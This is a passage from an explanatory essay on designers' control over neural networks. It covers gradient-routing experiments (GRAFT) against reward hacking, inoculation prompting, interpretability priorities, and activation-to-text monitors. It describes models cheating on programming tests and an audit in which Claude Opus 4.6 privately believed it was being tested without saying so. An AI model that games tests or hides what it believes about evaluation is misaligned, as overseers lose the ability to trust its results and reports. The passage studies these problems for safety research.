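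It is less clear how much of this was added risk, as defined earlier. Successful cheating earned full reward, so a program that perfectly maximised reward could cheat whenever it failed to find an honest solution. Adding the penalty to the specification would only steer that program towards the subtler cheats. GRAFT was safer because the final model did not pursue everything that had earned reward. But the prompt also included the rules of the game. If those rules are part of the specification, a fully controlled program would have followed them, and the cheating that GRAFT prevented was added risk.

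Ward and colleagues also compared more control with better data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. For GRAFT, they labeled only a fifth of the cheating records. They trained another copy of the model on data with all the cheating records removed. When a prompt then told the models to cheat, the copy trained on clean data cheated on about 30% of tasks, the same as before training, and the GRAFT model cheated on none. Both solved about the same number honestly. Without that prompt, nearly every method kept cheating below about 5%, so GRAFT had little advantage. The experiment used one run per method and 99 test tasks. Ward and colleagues also note that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is disobeying its user, which designers may not want.

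In six simpler environments, the model trained with routing often did worse at the intended task than one trained with penalties, perhaps because some useful skills had ended up in the deleted neurons. When the model got no practice using only the neurons to be kept, its performance fell to almost nothing in two of the environments. GRAFT can also fail if what the model learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were known to backfire, so the results don't show how often designers would need routing in practice.

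*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests inoculation with a learned label instead of an English sentence. Ordinary typed text can't reproduce this label. On reward hacking, the label leaked less than the other inoculation methods, but GRAFT leaked even less on every model tested. The label failed on two other tasks, including one where it worked as an instruction to be mean.

### How much control designers have now

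Designers can therefore block or supply a trait they can name, and they can choose which part of a network learns from a given example. Both methods give them much less control than writing the program themselves would. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing partly because they thought specifying a network's internals by hand was "likely infeasible". The GRAFT experiments with reinforcement learning used models with at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have.

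More precise control would require a better understanding of what to change. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break networks into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

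Partial explanations are more practical. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's activations into text, and it now runs monitors based on them on its deployed models. Lindsey's team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns a set of activations into a description, a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

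The training objective rewards a description for being useful to the second model, and doesn't directly reward it for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, and they checked their audit findings by other methods. But the inspection tool is itself a learned system, and its designers had to find out what it had learned, much as they would for the systems it inspects.

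Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of weights, and that earlier networks looked tangled largely because of fixable faults in their design and in the tools for studying them. In an improved version of one well-known image network, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none in the original. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. If it is right, designers will be much better at choosing what to block or delete, but they will still depend on training to produce the replacement.
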